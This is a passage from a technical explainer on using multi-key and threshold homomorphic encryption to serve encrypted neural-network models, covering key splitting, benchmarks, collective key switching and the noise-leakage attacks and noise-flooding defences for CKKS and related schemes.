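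López-Alt and colleagues proved that no general method can remove this last step. Suppose the owner could upload its weights once and take no further part. The host could then open an account, encrypt any prompt under that account's key, run the model and read the answer without anyone's help. It would have a program that it could run on any input but whose workings it could not see. Turning an arbitrary program into this form is called program obfuscation, and cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can do it for every program.

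The proof covers methods that work for every function, so it doesn't strictly rule out a special one for neural networks. But the owner might not want such a method. López-Alt and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that a server working without the other parties can always rerun the calculation with made-up inputs in place of theirs. A host that didn't need the owner could therefore query the model as often as it liked, and nobody could count the answers or stop it.

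In the protocol of López-Alt and colleagues, participants also use the last step to approve what the server has done. A model owner would like to do the same and help decrypt only real answers from its model. But, as in single-key blind decryption, the owner cannot tell from the number it receives what the host has computed. To deal with dishonest participants, López-Alt and colleagues add proofs, including short ones that let the others check a long calculation without repeating it.

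### The digit classifier of 2019

Chen and colleagues tested their scheme on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The image is encrypted under one key and the network under another. Its layers are:

- a convolution with windows of 4 × 4 pixels and five output channels, which gives 845 numbers
- a squaring of each of these numbers
- a fully connected layer from 845 numbers to 64
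- another squaring
- a fully connected layer from 64 numbers to 10, one score for each digit

The network, trained on 60,000 unencrypted images, has about 55,000 weights. They would take up around 0.2 MB as ordinary 32-bit numbers, but take up 18.5 MB when encrypted. Encrypting the weights took the owner 236 milliseconds, and encrypting an image took the user 31 milliseconds.

The host's part took 1.8 seconds per image on one thread of a laptop processor. The convolution and the first fully connected layer took about 0.7 seconds each, and the other three layers took about 0.35 seconds together. After the first fully connected layer, some slots hold partial sums, which could reveal more than the result itself. The host therefore clears those slots by multiplying the ciphertext by a list of ones and zeros, which uses one more level of the modulus.

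The network classified 98.4 percent of the test images correctly, the same as without encryption. Encryption changed the scores by less than one part in four billion. Chen and colleagues point out that this leaves plenty of room for the noise that the key holders add to their shares.

They compared their time with four earlier systems. CryptoNets, an early system that uses only homomorphic encryption, took 570 seconds to process about 8,000 images at once. That is 0.07 seconds per image for a full batch, but a user with a single image still waits 570 seconds. E2DM took 28.59 seconds for 64 images.

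MiniONN and Gazelle were faster for a single image, taking 1.28 and 0.03 seconds. Both combine homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, in which the parties compute together by exchanging messages. The user and the model's owner must both stay online throughout, at least one of them does work proportional to the size of the network, and the number of exchanges grows with the number of layers, which defeats the purpose of hiring a host. In the two-key design, the host does all the heavy work and the number of exchanges doesn't depend on the number of layers.

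These systems ran different networks on different machines, so the times are only a rough guide. But Gazelle was sixty times faster, which is too large a gap for those differences to explain, and it shows how much time an owner could save by running its own servers. The experiment is also seven years old, and its network is tiny by today's standards. The network needed no bootstrapping, although Chen and colleagues worked out how to bootstrap ciphertexts under several keys.

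### What each extra key costs

Chen and colleagues timed multiplication and rotation in multi-key CKKS on the same laptop. With polynomials of 16,384 coefficients, the setting they used for the digit classifier, they got these times:

| Keys involved | Products of keys to remove | Multiplication | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 59 ms | 24 ms |
| 2 | 3 | 165 ms | 49 ms |
| 4 | 10 | 521 ms | 95 ms |
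| 8 | 36 | 1,845 ms | 193 ms |

A rotation switches one part of the ciphertext for each key, so its time doubles when the number of keys doubles. A multiplication has to remove every product of two keys. One key gives only s², two keys give s_o², s_u² and s_o·s_u, and k keys give k(k+1)/2 products. The measured multiplication times grow almost as fast as the number of products, by factors of 2.8, 8.8 and 31 over a single key.

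The two-key row applies to a model owner and a user. Multiplications take about three times as long as with one key, rotations take twice as long, and ciphertexts are 50% larger. Multiplying by weights takes a little less computation than the table indicates, because the weights have a zero in the user's position and s_u² does not arise. Chen and colleagues caution that the single-key row is only a reference point, since schemes also differ in noise growth and memory. Still, a slowdown of two or three times is small next to the slowdown from computing on encrypted data at all.

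The host can save some of this time by preparing a key for s_o·s_u in advance and reusing it whenever that user sends a prompt. This removes up to a quarter of the work, but needs more storage and adds more noise. Chen and colleagues preferred the version without the prepared key.

### Newer multi-key schemes

*Asymptotically Faster Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption from Homomorphic Gadget Decomposition* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) redesigns the multiplication so that the computation grows in proportion to the number of keys instead of its square. It changes how the host splits numbers into small digits, so that the host can calculate with the digits directly and combine the contributions of many keys before the slow steps, instead of treating each pair separately. This matters a great deal for hospitals pooling data under dozens of keys, but much less for an owner and one user, who have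 only three products to remove.

Multi-key ciphertexts have also become smaller, at least in theory. Until recently, they all grew at least in proportion to the number of keys. *Fully-Succinct Multi-Key FHE & Rate-1 Simulatable Threshold Decryption from LWE* (Afshar and Goyal, 2026) constructs the first scheme whose ciphertexts stay the same size however many keys take part. With two keys, this reduces the size only a little. The scheme's decryption shares would help a model owner more, because each one is exactly as long as the message it helps decrypt. A short answer would therefore need only a short share, while a CKKS share is as large as a whole polynomial even if the answer is only ten scores.

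Software for multi-key FHE is harder to find than papers on it. In *Implementations of multi-key FHE schemes*, a thread on the OpenFHE forum, a user who had found only a Go implementation asked for implementations of the schemes by Chen and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. The reply was that OpenFHE supports only threshold encryption, because it is more efficient for many applications.

Much recent work on encrypted neural networks also uses a single key. In *EncFormer* (2026), a system for running transformers, the user holds the only secret key and the server has the weights in plaintext. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (2026) encrypts both the weights and the training data, but one trusted party holds the key to both and decrypts the finished model. Neither system needs a second key. An owner and a user need separate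 keys when each has something to hide from the other and a third company runs the machines.

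## How can one decryption key be split among several parties?

Every extra key in a multi-key calculation makes the ciphertexts larger and the host slower. Threshold encryption avoids this by using a single public key. The matching secret key exists only in pieces, each held by a different party, called a shareholder. A set number of shareholders must act together to decrypt. In *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, Mouchet (2023) worked out practical versions for CKKS and related schemes and built them into Lattigo, an open-source library.

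### Shares that add up

The simplest way to split a key s is into numbers that add up to it, such as s = s1 + s2 + s3. Decrypting a ciphertext (c0, c1) uses the key only in the term c1·s, which splits in the same way:

c1·s = c1·s1 + c1·s2 + c1·s3

Each shareholder multiplies c1 by its piece of the key, adds fresh noise, and sends the result as its decryption share. Anyone who has c0 and all three decryption shares can add them to get the message.

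In a toy example, the modulus q is 10,007, the scale is 100, and the key 3 is split into the shares 4, −3 and 2. The ciphertext (7,007, 1,234) encrypts 7. Each shareholder multiplies 1,234 by their share, which gives 4,936, −3,702 and 2,468. These add up to 3,702. Adding 7,007 gives 10,709, which is 702 modulo q, and dividing by the scale gives 7.02.

If two shareholders pool their pieces, 4 and −3, they know only that the key is 1 plus the third one's piece. Mouchet proves that in the real scheme, even if all the shareholders but one pool everything they have, they learn nothing about other people's encrypted data beyond the results, as long as they all follow the protocol.

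The shareholders can choose their pieces without talking to each other. Each piece has coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, like an ordinary CKKS key, so the sum of three pieces is a key with coefficients between −3 and 3. This larger key increases the noise in a fresh ciphertext roughly in proportion to the number of shareholders, which hardly matters for two or three.

### Any two out of three

If the key is split into shares that add up to it, one missing shareholder prevents decryption. Shamir's secret sharing (1979) lets any t of n shareholders decrypt.

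For any two of three, it hides the key on a straight line. Take the line 3 + 4,000x, with all arithmetic modulo 10,007. Its height at x = 0 is the key, 3. The shareholders get the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 4,003, 8,003 and 1,996. One point says nothing about the height at zero, because a line through it can cross zero at any height. Two points fix the line:

- The first and second shareholders get 2 × 4,003 − 8,003 = 3.
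- The second and third get 3 × 8,003 − 2 × 1,996 = 20,017, which leaves 3.

To require t shareholders instead of two, the line becomes a polynomial of degree t − 1.

The multipliers depend on who takes part. The second shareholder multiplies its piece by −1 when it works with the first, and by 3 when it works with the third. Once the shareholders know who is taking part, each multiplies its piece by the right number, which gives them shares that add up to s. They can then decrypt as before, without anyone reassembling the key.

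The shareholders have to do this multiplication before they add noise. The multipliers for the first and third shareholders are 5,005 and 5,003. If someone multiplied a finished decryption share by 5,005, a noise of 1 would grow to about half the modulus and hide the message.

### Making the keys together

The user needs a public key to encrypt the prompt, and the host needs evaluation keys to compute. The shareholders can make both without any of them learning the decryption key s.

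To make the public key, the shareholders first agree on a public random value a. Shareholder i publishes b_i = −a·s_i plus a little noise. Adding these up gives −a·s plus noise, which is an ordinary public key for s.

The evaluation key is harder, because it encrypts s², and s² contains products of different shareholders' pieces. Mouchet's protocol takes two rounds. Leaving out the noise that hides each published value, it goes like this:

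1. Shareholder i draws another small secret, u_i, and publishes −u_i·a + s_i and s_i·a. The sums over all shareholders are H = −u·a + s and K = s·a, where u is the sum of the u_i.
2. Shareholder i publishes s_i·H and (u_i − s_i)·K. The sum of all these is s·H + (u − s)·K, in which the terms with u cancel, leaving s² − s·K.

The pair (s² − s·K, K) is an encryption of s² under s, because adding s times the second part to the first gives s². With s = 3, u = 5 and a = 1,000, H is −4,997 and K is 3,000. The second round then gives 3 × −4,997 + 2 × 3,000 = −8,991, which equals 9 − 3 × 3,000. As with a single key, the real protocol produces a list of such pairs, one for each digit. Park later found a one-round version.

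The shareholders need a separate rotation key for every distance by which the model rotates its slots, and each key takes one round to generate. In one of Mouchet's tests, these keys accounted for about three quarters of the setup overhead, and each party sent and received 43 MB in all during setup. The shareholders run the setup only once, and the host can use the keys for any number of calculations.

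To let any t of n decrypt, each shareholder then splits its own piece with Shamir's method and privately sends one point to each of the others. Each shareholder adds up the points it receives and keeps only the total. The totals lie on a single polynomial whose value at zero is the decryption key s. Implementing this in Lattigo took fewer than a hundred extra lines of code.

A simpler method is for one party, called a trusted dealer, to generate s and all the public keys, hand out the pieces of s and delete its own copy. But a dealer that keeps a copy can decrypt everything encrypted under that key, and nobody can check that it has deleted s. Making the model owner the dealer adds no risk to the weights, which the owner already knows, but the prompts would be no better protected from the owner than if it held the only key.

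Some schemes still depend on a dealer, including *Tulva*, which Cini, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) designed for large groups of shareholders. The researchers say that general methods for secure computation could in principle replace the dealer, but they leave an efficient protocol to future work.

### The host's work stays the same

The host adds, multiplies and rotates threshold ciphertexts as it would with a single key. A ciphertext still has two parts, and the number of shareholders does not affect how long a multiplication takes. Mouchet concludes that threshold encryption is more efficient when the parties are known in advance, and that multi-key encryption suits parties who join as they please.

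The shareholders can also help refresh a ciphertext that has used up its multiplications. Each shareholder sends the host a decryption share with a random mask in it, along with a fresh encryption of that mask. The host gets the message minus all the masks, rounds off the noise, and adds the encrypted masks back. This gives a fresh ciphertext without the slow bootstrapping step.

Mouchet tested refreshing on a product of encrypted lists from 1,024 parties, using the whole-number scheme BFV. Compared with larger encryption settings that needed no refresh, it cut the server's time from 29 seconds to 6, but each party sent and received about 5 MB more. Others have adapted the method to CKKS. For a hosted model, though, the holders of the key shares would have to respond in the middle of every calculation, and a deep network needs many refreshes for a single answer.

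### Getting the answer to the user

If the user holds one of the key shares, the other holders send their decryption shares to the user, who adds its own and reads the answer. Nobody can read the prompt or the answer without the user's key share. But the joint key is then specific to that group. Aloufi and Hu (2019), in *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys*, point out that a service with P clients would need P joint keys and P encrypted copies of the model.

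Even the small digit classifier of 2019 took up 18.5 MB once encrypted, so a thousand users would need 18.5 GB of weights and a thousand sets of evaluation keys. The owner would also have to help generate keys each time someone signed up.

If the user holds no share, one encrypted copy can serve everybody. The user encrypts the prompt under the shareholders' public key, and the answer comes out under the same key. The shareholders then have to turn it into a ciphertext that the user can decrypt. They could each send the user a decryption share over a private connection, but Mouchet's collective public-key switching needs no private connections. Suppose the user has a secret key t and a public key (b, a), where b = −a·t plus a little noise. The steps are:

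1. The host sends c1, the second part of the encrypted answer, to every shareholder, who also has the user's public key.
2. Shareholder i draws a small random number u_i and computes h_i = c1·s_i + u_i·b + f_i, where f_i is fresh noise large enough to hide the noise already in the answer. This is a decryption share covered by a mask that only the user can remove.
3. Shareholder i also computes k_i = u_i·a plus a little noise, which the user needs to remove the mask, and sends both numbers to the host.
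4. The host adds up the h_i to get h and the k_i to get k, and sends the user the ciphertext (c0 + h, k).
5. The user computes c0 + h + k·t. The masks cancel, because b + a·t is almost zero, and what remains is c0 + c1·s, the message plus noise.

Take the toy ciphertext (7,007, 1,234) again, with the key 3 split into 1 for the owner and 2 for the host. The user's secret key is 5 and its public key is (5,008, 1,000). The owner picks u = 2 and noises of 4 and 1:

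1 × 1,234 + 2 × 5,008 + 4 = 11,254, which leaves 1,247

2 × 1,000 + 1 = 2,001

The host picks u = 3 and noises of −3 and −1, and gets 7,482 and 2,999 in the same way. The sums are 8,729 and 5,000, so the new ciphertext is (5,729, 5,000). The user computes 5,729 + 5 × 5,000 = 30,729, which leaves 708, or 7.08. The added noise makes this 0.06 higher than the result of ordinary decryption.

The answer stays secret even if anyone can see all the numbers the parties exchange. The shareholders need no contact with the user, who can collect the finished ciphertext later. In Mouchet's tests on another product of encrypted lists, the switch required 25 milliseconds of computing and 3 MB of traffic per party, whether there were 32 parties or 128.

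Chen, Ju and colleagues (2024) use this step in *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* to deliver predictions from an encrypted neural network. They chose it because an eavesdropper who collected plain decryption shares could add them up and read the prediction.

The shareholders must be sure the public key is the user's. If they take it from the host, a malicious host can send its own public key instead and read the answer. Mouchet's protocol assumes the parties can verify who sent each message, so the user has to sign its key or send it directly to the shareholders.

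### Who should hold the shares?

Who holds the key shares determines who could steal the weights and who could stop the service. The table leaves out cases where the host is unavailable, which stop any of these services.

| Shareholders | Smallest coalition that recovers the weights | Smallest coalition that reads a prompt | Smallest absence that stops service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and host, both needed | The host and whoever gets the owner's share | Owner and host | The owner |
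| Owner, host and user, all needed | The host, the user and whoever gets the owner's share | Owner, host and user | The owner |
| Committee of five, any three needed | The host and three members | The host and three members | Three members |

Splitting the key between the owner and the host achieves little, because the same coalitions threaten the weights and the prompts as when the owner holds the whole key. The main gain is that a thief who breaks into the owner's machine gets only half of the key. But a thief who also breaks into the host gets the other half and the encrypted weights.

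Adding the user as a third shareholder protects the prompts, since nobody can decrypt them without the user's piece. The host's piece is then unnecessary because the owner's piece already protects the weights, so two pieces are enough, as in multi-key encryption. The drawback is that each user needs a separate copy of the model.

The owner must keep the rule that all three parties take part in decryption. If any two were enough, the service could run without the owner, but the host and a user could together recover the weights, and the host can open a user account itself.

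A committee is the only arrangement in the table that lets the owner go offline after encrypting the weights under the committee's public key. The committee's members could be companies that have no other part in the service. When a new user signs up, the members need only that user's public key. This is simpler than splitting a conversion key among proxies, where the owner has to prepare new pieces for every user.

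Requiring more members to decrypt makes the weights harder to leak but the service easier to interrupt. If the threshold is t of n members, any t members can give the weights to the host, and the absence of any n − t + 1 members stops the service. These two numbers always add up to n + 1. With five members and a threshold of three, both are three. With a threshold of five, the host can get the weights only if all five members cooperate, but a single failure stops the service.

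The owner must also trust that no t members will collude with the host. Many existing systems for computing on secret data split the work between two companies and assume they won't cooperate, which Mouchet warns might not be realistic. A committee depends on the same kind of assumption but involves more parties. If the host is a member, it needs only t − 1 others to collude with it.

Splitting the key among parties that don't include the model's owner can expose the weights. In the system of Chen, Ju and colleagues, each client holds part of the data for a prediction, and the clients share the key among themselves. Up to all but one of them can collude without learning the others' data. But the server's network is encrypted under the clients' key, so all the clients together could decrypt its weights if they obtained the encrypted copy. The owner could not stop them because it holds no share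 of the key.

### A shared key for the model and a separate key for each user

A committee that holds the only key can read the prompts as well as the weights. Aloufi and Hu's hybrid design fixes this by combining threshold and multi-key encryption. It lets several model owners pool their models without showing them to each other. For example, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion could jointly work out a customer's credit score. Each owner contributes a decision tree, and a cloud server runs all the trees and picks the most common result.

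The owners rarely change, so they share one threshold key and encrypt all their trees under it. Each client encrypts its data under its own key. The server joins the two keys by multi-key computation, which treats the owners as a single party. To decrypt, the server sends one part of the encrypted result to all the owners, adds up their decryption shares and passes the total to the client. The client finishes the decryption with its own key. The server can see the owners' total, but it does not reveal the result without the client's key.

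Aloufi and Hu compared the number of encrypted copies of the models and the size of each ciphertext for N owners. They used BGV, in which an ordinary ciphertext consists of two polynomials. For ten owners, their formulas give these figures:

| Design | Encrypted copies of each model | Polynomials per ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| One joint key for the owners and each client | One per client | 2 |
| Multi-key encryption, with a key for each owner and client | 1 | 22 |
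| Hybrid | 1 | 4 |

Plain multi-key ciphertexts have 2(N + 1) polynomials in their setting, while the hybrid's always have four. The saving is just as useful in the 2019 design for CKKS, where a ciphertext has only one more polynomial than the number of keys. With ten owners and a client, it would have 12 polynomials, compared with three for the hybrid. With a single owner and no committee, the hybrid is the same as ordinary two-key encryption and saves nothing.

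The material from which the server builds its evaluation keys is hard to make. It depends on the individual bits of the owners' joint secret key, and adding up several owners' keys bit by bit under encryption involves slow multiplications. Aloufi and Hu suggest that a trusted party could generate the joint key and this material, then hand out the shares. They call this a small security trade-off, but it might be a large one for rival credit agencies, because the trusted party could decrypt all their models.

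A single model owner with a committee can avoid the problem by acting as the dealer. It generates the model's secret key, uses it to make the evaluation keys, splits the secret key among the committee and encrypts the weights. It learns nothing it should not, because that key encrypts only its own model, and prompts are encrypted under the users' keys, which the owner never sees.

In this arrangement the host still needs t committee members to recover the weights, but even the host, the owner and the whole committee together cannot decrypt a prompt. One encrypted copy of the model serves all users, and the owner can go offline. The host must compute under two keys instead of one, and the committee must still take part in every answer. Aloufi and Hu assume all parties follow the protocol, and they analyse the sizes and the number of messages without timing an implementation. Mouchet also considers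 such hybrids promising, and suggests that a fixed group could train a model under a threshold key and let outsiders query it with their own keys.

### When the shareholders are not all online

Cini and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of threshold decryption. In a synchronous scheme, the shareholders must know who is taking part before they can make valid decryption shares. Some of these schemes are interactive, so the participants must all be online at the same time to exchange messages in at least two rounds. In an asynchronous scheme, each shareholder makes its decryption share alone, and anyone can collect t of them in any order, even over a long period.

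Mouchet's scheme, in which any t of n shareholders can decrypt, is synchronous because each shareholder must know who is taking part to choose its multiplier in Shamir's method. In practice, the host asks who is available, picks t members and tells them who is in the group. If one of them fails to reply, the host must start again with another group.

A new decryption attempt cannot reuse the same ciphertext, because a shareholder that sends two decryption shares for the same c1, each with new noise, reveals information about the value the noise is meant to hide. Mouchet proposes adding a fresh encryption of zero to the ciphertext before each new attempt, which changes c1 but not the message.

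This is a small burden for a committee of professionally run servers. A member's failure causes a short delay, and the owner does not have to be present. Brakerski, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Threshold FHE with Efficient Asynchronous Decryption* that existing schemes often make the unrealistic assumption that participants are known in advance, stay available over several rounds and agree on who is taking part. These objections are fair for large, changing groups, such as the committees that decrypt results on a blockchain, but less so for five companies under contract.

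When the shares add up to the key, every shareholder takes part in each decryption, so there are no multipliers to choose and the decryption shares can arrive in any order. An owner that holds one of these shares could therefore come online once an hour, process all the waiting answers and disconnect. Users could accept that wait for a batch of documents to be summarised overnight, but not for a conversation. No asynchronous scheme can remove the wait, because such schemes only free the shareholders from coordinating. For users to get answers at any time, the owner has to let others decrypt without it.

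Asynchronous decryption with a threshold below n also requires more storage or a larger modulus in the two methods by Boneh and colleagues that Mouchet discusses. In the first, the key material each shareholder stores grows faster than the fourth power of the number of shareholders. The second keeps the pieces small but multiplies the modulus by a factor that grows as the cube of n! (n factorial). This adds about 21 bits to the modulus for five shareholders and 183 for twenty, a large part of the few hundred bits in a typical modulus. Both methods also rely on a trusted dealer.

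Brakerski and colleagues reduced the increase in the modulus to an amount proportional to the number of shareholders, and say that their techniques also work for CKKS. The method of Cini and colleagues works with almost every homomorphic scheme in use. It does not work with CKKS, which is a serious gap for encrypted neural networks, because CKKS gives approximate results that do not meet the method's condition for correct decryption.

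### NIST's call for threshold schemes

There is currently no official standard for building such a service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is collecting designs under terms set out in January 2026 in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). The call covers threshold versions of many kinds of cryptography, including homomorphic encryption. NIST aims to build public reference material that experts will analyse and that may lead to recommendations. The call requires proofs of security against shareholders who break the protocol, a case that Mouchet's proofs do not cover.

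Teams must present a preview before submitting a full package with a specification, open-source code and test results. According to NIST, the third and last round of preview talks ended on 13 October 2026. The three rounds had 60 entries, most for digital signatures and other ordinary cryptography. Only five are in NIST's category for fully homomorphic encryption, which allows both addition and multiplication on encrypted data: PANTHERIA, Kryptallage, MOZI, Tulva and one from Zama. NIST had said it would confirm the deadlines for full packages only after the third round.

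CKKS is not well represented among these entries. *PANTHERIA Preview* (Polyakov, 2026) announced threshold versions of BFV, BGV and FHEW, a scheme for logic gates, but not of CKKS. Zama's entry is based on TFHE, which also works on exact values. A model owner who wants to split a CKKS key will therefore probably have to rely on research libraries such as Lattigo for some time.

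## What does a decryption share leak, and what does hiding it cost?

When the user adds up the decryption shares of an answer, the sum contains more than the answer:

c0 + c1·s + f = m + e + f

Here f is the fresh noise the key holders add to their shares. The user needs only m, but also receives e, the noise that the computation left in the ciphertext. Because e depends on the secret key s and on the weights, the key holders must make f large enough to hide it. They must do this even if the host computes every ciphertext honestly and asks them to decrypt only answers.

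### How an answer gives away the key

The same leak can occur when one owner holds the whole key. Suppose the owner decrypts the toy ciphertext (7,007, 1,234), with q = 10,007 and a scale of 100. The owner gets 702 and sends the user 7.02. The user multiplies by 100 to recover 702 and obtains the ciphertext from the host. Subtracting 7,007 from 702 gives −6,305, which is 3,702 modulo 10,007. Dividing that by 1,234 gives 3, the owner's key.

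In the real scheme, one answer gives thousands of such equations, one for each coefficient. The key has the same number of unknown coefficients, so ordinary linear algebra solves for them. A host that opens an account has both the ciphertexts and the answers, so it can recover the key alone.

An owner who decrypts alone can hide the noise by rounding the result. If the owner sends 7 instead of 7.02, or only the most likely label, the user learns almost nothing about the noise. But an owner who sends a decryption share cannot round the result, because the user finishes the decryption and sees every digit.

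### Why a little noise is not enough

A small f is enough to stop the user from finding s by dividing by c1, because it turns the equation back into a ring learning with errors problem, which the user cannot solve. But the user may still be able to find s from e.

When the host divides a ciphertext by the scale, it rounds both parts to whole numbers. Suppose the rounding changes c0 by 0.1 and c1 by 0.4. This adds 0.1 + 0.4·s to the noise, and the host knows both rounding errors because it did the division. If the noise is 1.3, s must be 3. *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures* (Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues) cites earlier work showing that this rounding noise outweighs the rest of the noise after such a division.

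To see the noise, an attacker has to separate it from the message, which a user can do by sending the same prompt repeatedly. The message stays the same while the rounding errors change, so any differences between the answers come from noise.

The fresh noise f makes each answer less precise, but it averages out over many answers. Suppose f is typically about 10 and the rounding errors of c1 are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A single answer then gives an estimate of s that is typically off by about 35. Combining 100,000 answers reduces the typical error to 0.11, which is small enough for the attacker to round the estimate to the right whole number.

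### The attacks of 2021 and 2024

Li and Micciancio published the attack on CKKS in 2021. IND-CPA, the standard security definition for homomorphic encryption, considers an attacker who can encrypt messages but never sees a decryption. Their paper defined a stricter test, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker also receives decryptions of honestly computed ciphertexts whose messages it already knows. Each CKKS decryption contains the noise as well as the message, so an attacker who knows the message learns the noise. Li and Micciancio used this to recover secret keys from most of the main CKKS libraries.

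They also claimed that exact schemes, such as BFV, BGV and TFHE, pass the stricter test because decryption rounds the noise away. In 2024, two teams showed that many implementations fail it. Both teams exploited decryption errors, which happen when the noise grows so large that rounding gives the wrong message.

In *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes*, Checri, Sirdey and colleagues measure the noise by adding an encryption of 0 to itself until it decrypts to 1. Say q is 10,000, and a ciphertext decrypts to 0 if its noise is below 2,500. If the original noise is 7, the noise in 357 copies adds up to 2,499 and the sum still decrypts to 0, while the noise in 358 copies adds up to 2,506 and the sum decrypts to 1. Only a noise of 7 fits both results. The attacker does this for thousands of ciphertexts, works out which noises have the same sign, and solves the linear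 equations for the key.

The attack worked on BFV or BGV in the libraries SEAL, OpenFHE and Lattigo, including Lattigo's threshold version, and on TFHElib. It typically took less than an hour on an average laptop. It failed on HElib's version of BGV because HElib tracks an upper limit on the noise and does not decrypt a ciphertext that exceeds it.

Cheon, Choe and colleagues, in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, broke OpenFHE's default BFV settings in a similar way. They showed that the earlier reasoning failed because Li and Micciancio's proof assumed that wrong decryptions almost never happen, whereas libraries use rough estimates of the noise to keep their settings small. They also attacked TFHE-rs, Zama's library. At its default settings, about one refresh in 2^40 fails, so finding a single failure would take around 300 years on one processor thread. In a simulation,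 256 failures were enough to recover the key. They extended this attack to Noah's Ark, a threshold scheme built on TFHE.

These attacks on exact schemes are a smaller worry for a model owner, because an honest host that always runs the same network would not add a ciphertext to itself hundreds of times. But the CKKS attack needs only an answer and its ciphertext, without any unusual calculation or failure.

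### Hiding the noise under more noise

The usual defence is noise flooding, in which the key holders add enough fresh noise to hide e almost completely. Suppose e is either 0 or 3, and a key holder adds a random whole number from 0 to 999. The total is then between 0 and 999 if e is 0, or between 3 and 1,002 if e is 3. An attacker can tell the two cases apart only if the total is below 3 or above 999, which happens three times in a thousand.

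To make this as rare as one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion, the flooding has to be about 2^40 times as large as e. Cryptographers call this 40 bits of statistical security. If e is about 2^10, f must be about 2^50. The message then has to be large enough to stand out above f, which makes the modulus and the shares larger:

| | Without flooding | With flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the decrypted answer | 2^10 | 2^50 |
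| Message precision above the noise | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Modulus at decryption | about 30 bits | about 70 bits |
| One share, with 16,384 coefficients | 61 KB | 143 KB |

The host also has to send the key holders a ciphertext part of the same size as the share. All of this adds little traffic for a single answer, but the effect on the calculation can be larger, especially in CKKS.

To make room for flooding, the host has to calculate more precisely from the start, with a scale of about 70 bits instead of 30, because multiplying the finished answer by a large number would multiply e as well. Each level of multiplication uses up as many bits of the modulus as the scale has, so six levels, the depth of the 2019 digit classifier, would use 420 bits instead of 180. A larger modulus also weakens the encryption unless the polynomials get longer, and longer polynomials make every operation slower.

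If the modulus stays the same, noise flooding reduces the precision of the answer. Bergamaschi and colleagues say that adding enough noise for a security proof leaves CKKS with 8 or 16 bits of precision at reasonable settings. Checri and colleagues conclude that threshold CKKS is either insecure or so noisy that its results may lose their precision, which makes it much less attractive.

That seems too pessimistic for classification, because choosing between ten labels takes far less precision than a scientific calculation. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system in which several organisations fine-tune a model together using threshold CKKS, needs only a few bits of precision from a 45-bit scale. With noise of 2^10, that scale would allow flooding of 2^40 and still leave five bits for the answer, but this gives only 30 bits of statistical security.

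### How much hiding is enough?

Not all designers choose forty bits. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) follows a guideline that sets the variance of the flooding to 2^λ times that of the ciphertext noise, where λ is the security level. With λ = 128, the standard deviation of the flooding is 2^64 times that of the noise, and the modulus in the paper's example grows to about 94 bits.

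As with conversion keys, the flooding has to grow with the square root of the number of decryptions. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this is enough. An older way of adding up the risks required flooding proportional to the number of decryptions. For a million answers, the square-root rule makes the flooding about ten bits smaller.

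In the example, a million answers would raise the flooding to about 2^60 and the modulus to 80 bits.

Bergamaschi and colleagues studied how much security remains with much less flooding. They considered only semi-honest attackers, who watch an honest calculation without choosing the inputs to suit an attack. At the low end, the flooding is only as large as the noise already in the ciphertext and reduces precision by one bit. They developed fast estimates of how much each further decryption helps an attacker find the key, so that an operator can limit the number of answers and decide when to change the key. They suggest that losing 10 or 15 bits of security might be acceptable if the scheme starts with 256.

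The model behind these estimates requires each calculation to use fresh inputs that are never reused. A hosted model uses the same encrypted weights for every answer, so an owner cannot apply the estimates without further analysis.

CKKS software may not add noise flooding unless the operator turns it on. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) uses OpenFHE's default mode, which adds none, and explicitly claims no IND-CPA-D security. For protection, the operator must turn on flooding, run a separate pass to estimate the noise of the planned calculation, and generate a fresh key pair. Attackers can get around the protection if the operator sets it up for one calculation and then runs another. An owner who replaces a model with one of a different design therefore has to estimate the noise again.

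### Attempts to use less noise

In 2023, Boudgoust and Scholl proposed a threshold scheme whose flooding noise scales with the number of decryptions instead of requiring a factor like 2^40. They used the Rényi divergence, a different measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to prove that an attacker could not recover a whole encrypted message. They then used a general transformation to get the usual, stronger guarantee that an attacker cannot tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains.

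Passelègue and Stehlé, in *Low Communication Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, broke that transformation in 2024. In simplified form, their attack works like this:

1. The attacker receives a ciphertext (c0, c1) and has to work out which of two messages it contains.
2. It encrypts the leading digits of c1 as a message of its own.
3. It runs a special evaluation step that leaves the message unchanged but makes the noise equal to those digits times s.
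4. It asks for a decryption, which reveals the noise and therefore most of c1·s.
5. It adds this to c0 and reads the message.

Passelègue and Stehlé built a scheme with this special step as a counterexample, so they did not break any system in use. But Boudgoust and Scholl's proof was supposed to cover every scheme with certain properties, and this scheme had them. After learning of the flaw from Passelègue and Stehlé, Boudgoust and Scholl limited their claim to attackers who choose all their requests before seeing the ciphertext they want to read.

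Passelègue and Stehlé also explain why a small f cannot be enough in general for BFV and CKKS. When the host multiplies two ciphertexts, the noise in each gets multiplied by the message in the other. For example, if every factor carries a noise of 2, the products 0 × 0 and 1,000 × 0 both equal 0, but the first has a noise of 2 × 2 = 4 and the second has 1,002 × 2 = 2,004. A small f would not hide that difference.

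In their own design, the server adds the large noise and then shrinks the ciphertext before sending it to the shareholders. The shares can then be small, and the shareholders add only a little noise, however many answers they decrypt. But the server must keep its random numbers secret. In a model service the server is the host, which could pass those numbers to a user or use the service through its own account. Okada and Takagi (2026), in *Threshold FHE with Short Decryption Shares without a Semi-trusted Server*, get short shares without such a server.

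### Attacks on schemes with a threshold below n

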